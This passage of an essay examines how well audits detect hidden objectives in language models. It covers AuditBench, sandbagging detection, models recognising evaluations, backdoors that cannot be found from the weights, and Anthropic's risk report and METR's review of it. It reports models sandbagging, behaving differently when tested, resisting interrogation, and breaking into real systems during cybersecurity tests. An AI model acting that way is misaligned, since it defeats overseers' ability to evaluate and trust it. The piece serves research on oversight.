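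This contradicts AuditBench less directly than it seems to. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and the training data may have mattered more, because the documents described the flaws in plain English. The AuditBench agent never saw any training data. Its best tools also needed access that a chat window doesn't give, plus a second model to write the prompts. Only one team worked in the black-box condition, so its failure is weak evidence about black-box methods in general.

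A second auditing game supports the same conclusion as the first, though. Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. The best kind of access seems to depend on what the model is hiding, which an auditor of a new model doesn't know.

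### From finding secrets to showing there are none

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit with a 58% success rate finds nothing. The chance that the model has a behaviour and the audit misses it is 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. The chance that the model has none is 0.9. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance that something is there is now

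*0.042 / (0.042 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%*

If the audit succeeds 22.2% of the time, the figure falls only to about 8%. To lower it to 0.1%, the audit would have to catch about 99% of such behaviours.

An auditor does better to vary the tools than to use one tool many times, because the same tool tends to miss the same behaviours. Repeated runs therefore help less than they would if they were independent, when a 58% chance of success per run would make 16 failures in a row almost impossible. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the model that praises only Anthropic's researchers, but with assisted user sampling the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

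The calculation is also generous to the auditor. The AuditBench agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and had instructions to find it. It always submitted ten guesses, with no penalty for the nine or ten that were wrong. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure what the agent would report about a model without one. A real auditor has nobody to mark the guesses, and must check each suspicion and decide when to stop looking. Ordinary models also have quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's, and they warn that agents may have found problems that nobody implanted.

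The more serious weakness is that the 58% comes from implanted behaviours. Chemists do something similar when they test water for lead, adding a known amount of lead to part of the sample and checking how much of it their instrument detects. Lead atoms are all alike, so an instrument that detects the added lead will also detect lead from old pipes, provided both are in the same chemical form. Nobody knows whether implanted objectives are similar enough to those that arise in ordinary training for the same reasoning to work.

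Techniques that find the behaviours in AuditBench may not find objectives that form during ordinary training. Each behaviour in AuditBench was designed individually, can be described in a sentence, and came from a short extra round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small part of a model's representations, in a way researchers can read. An objective that formed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely across those representations. The PRISM-4 models could also describe their own behaviours, since they confessed readily until the team trained them not to. Another model might have a tendency it cannot describe, and no technique for extracting confessions would reveal it.

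Objectives that arise by accident might instead be much easier to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to withstand interrogation. The insecure-code model, for example, gave itself a poor score for alignment when asked. But no one can measure how often auditors find naturally arising objectives without a collection of models known to have them. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that auditors should test their tools on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind will best match future ones.

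### Electrons behave the same in a test

Quantum mechanics describes how a chemist's instruments disturb electrons, and the disturbance doesn't depend on why the chemist is measuring. Magnesium atoms have the same ground state in a university laboratory as in a factory. A chemist can therefore learn how a substance behaves in use by testing a sample under the same temperature, pressure and other physical conditions.

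The text of a test often differs from the text a language model receives in real use. A test scenario may involve a company with an invented name, or an incriminating e-mail may turn up too conveniently. Different text produces different activations, and training can attach a behaviour to that difference as easily as to any other. The model doesn't need to be aware of anything for this to happen. Ordinary software did the same in Volkswagen's diesel cars. It detected official emissions tests by signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a network could acquire an equivalent in training without anyone intending it.

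AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports results from AISI's pre-release tests of models. 凤凰网's news article on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Anthropic's Fable 5.2) considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may behave as it would anywhere else. The figure also comes from a single test. Even so, it means that testers can't assume the model treats their scenarios as real, and the statistical bounds from clean tests depend on that assumption. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and recognizes nine tests in ten, a million clean tests count as only 100,000. The upper bound then rises from 3 failures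 per million uses to 30 per million.

Some evidence connects a model's recognition of a test with its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a white-box check that Anthropic ran on transcripts from its automated audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judging model scored it from 1 to 10 for signs that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that these signs were connected to a concrete choice by the audited model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

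cheema's complaint is that Anthropic published almost nothing about what difference this made. A connection to a choice could mean that the model behaved better because it took the situation for a test, but it could also mean something harmless, such as a remark that the scenario looked artificial. cheema argues that the important property is whether behaviour stays the same with and without the belief, since a model with that property could recognize every test and the results would still be informative. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask for this consistency. They allow the model to say that it suspects a test but advise it to act as if the consequences may be real.

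Researchers can investigate the effect directly by changing the activations that represent being tested. Tim Tian Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to write a certain kind of code annotation only during evaluations. Adding a suitable direction to its activations made the model write code as it did outside evaluations, even when the prompt contained clear signs of a test. Anthropic also suppressed such representations in Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions, but little change on most other tests. Psychologists' subjects also notice when they are being studied, but psychologists have no comparable method. However, as with activation patching, the altered activations may never occur in normal use.

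### A developer's case for low risk, and a review of it

Developers already have to decide how much to rely on an audit that finds nothing. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in detail that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by misusing their access to an organization's systems. One of its claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour broadly and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the details of how it trained the current models, and its audits of them. For misalignment that appears only in particular situations, Anthropic makes a weaker claim, that the expected harm is low.

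Much of this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. If a model had them, a lack of evidence would mean much less. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. Anthropic attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests.

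On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

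A model that is too limited to do great harm may still have a hidden objective, so METR can agree about the risk without agreeing that the model has no such objective. The argument from limited capabilities will also become less convincing as models improve, and developers will then have to rely more on the parts of the case that METR found weak.

### What training leaves behind

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for some networks, full access to the weights is not enough to detect a behaviour that the trainer has deliberately planted. They don't show that ordinary training, in which nobody is trying to hide anything, produces objectives that are impossible to find.

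A developer auditing its own model can also keep much more than the final weights, including the training data, the rewards, transcripts of what the model did during training, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. These records can help explain where a behaviour came from, and an auditor can use them to investigate questions that nobody thought of during training.

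Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from reinforcement learning. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

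This search is much more thorough than any set of test prompts, and it covers what the models did when no auditor was questioning them. But it was a search for visible events, and a hidden objective may leave no comparable sign. The reviewer was itself a Claude model and could overlook things. The fourth incident also shows that a search can miss a case because someone left out the relevant transcripts.

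Saved checkpoints can help a developer find when a behaviour appeared and which training data contributed to it. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and finds a worrying behaviour in the final model. If the behaviour persisted once it appeared, the developer can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten tests are enough to find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which it appeared, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The developer can then look for suspect examples in the data used in that interval and retrain from the earlier checkpoint without them. If the behaviour doesn't come back, those examples probably contributed to it.

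A developer can in principle log every training example and every update to a model's weights. No natural science has such complete records. The closest may be an experiment with *E. coli* bacteria that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can thaw an old one to rerun evolution from that point. When one population began to feed on citrate, they used the frozen samples to investigate which earlier changes had made that possible. But they have no record of every mutation and death between samples.

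Researchers can add to these records by comparing activations before and after a stage of training. Minder and colleagues had a language model make such comparisons, and it identified the subject of the extra training far more accurately than programs that only questioned the trained model. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature became more active before any misaligned answers appeared.

Taylor, who worked on AISI's auditing game, writes in a personal note that oversight is currently "pretty decent". In Taylor's view, people can usually catch models that misbehave deliberately, and can usually find a hidden goal that someone has designed into a model if the model is aware of the goal. But Taylor also suspects that researchers may be playing on "easy-mode", since more capable models will be better at recognizing tests and at tasks that humans struggle to check. By December, the institute's researchers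 reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Records are also less useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for, as Engels and Nanda found when they tried to filter their fine-tuning data. Someone searching the insecure-code dataset for praise of Nazis would have thought it harmless.

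Most outsiders never see these records. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, without access to the training data or checkpoints, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects to conduct future reviews on different terms.
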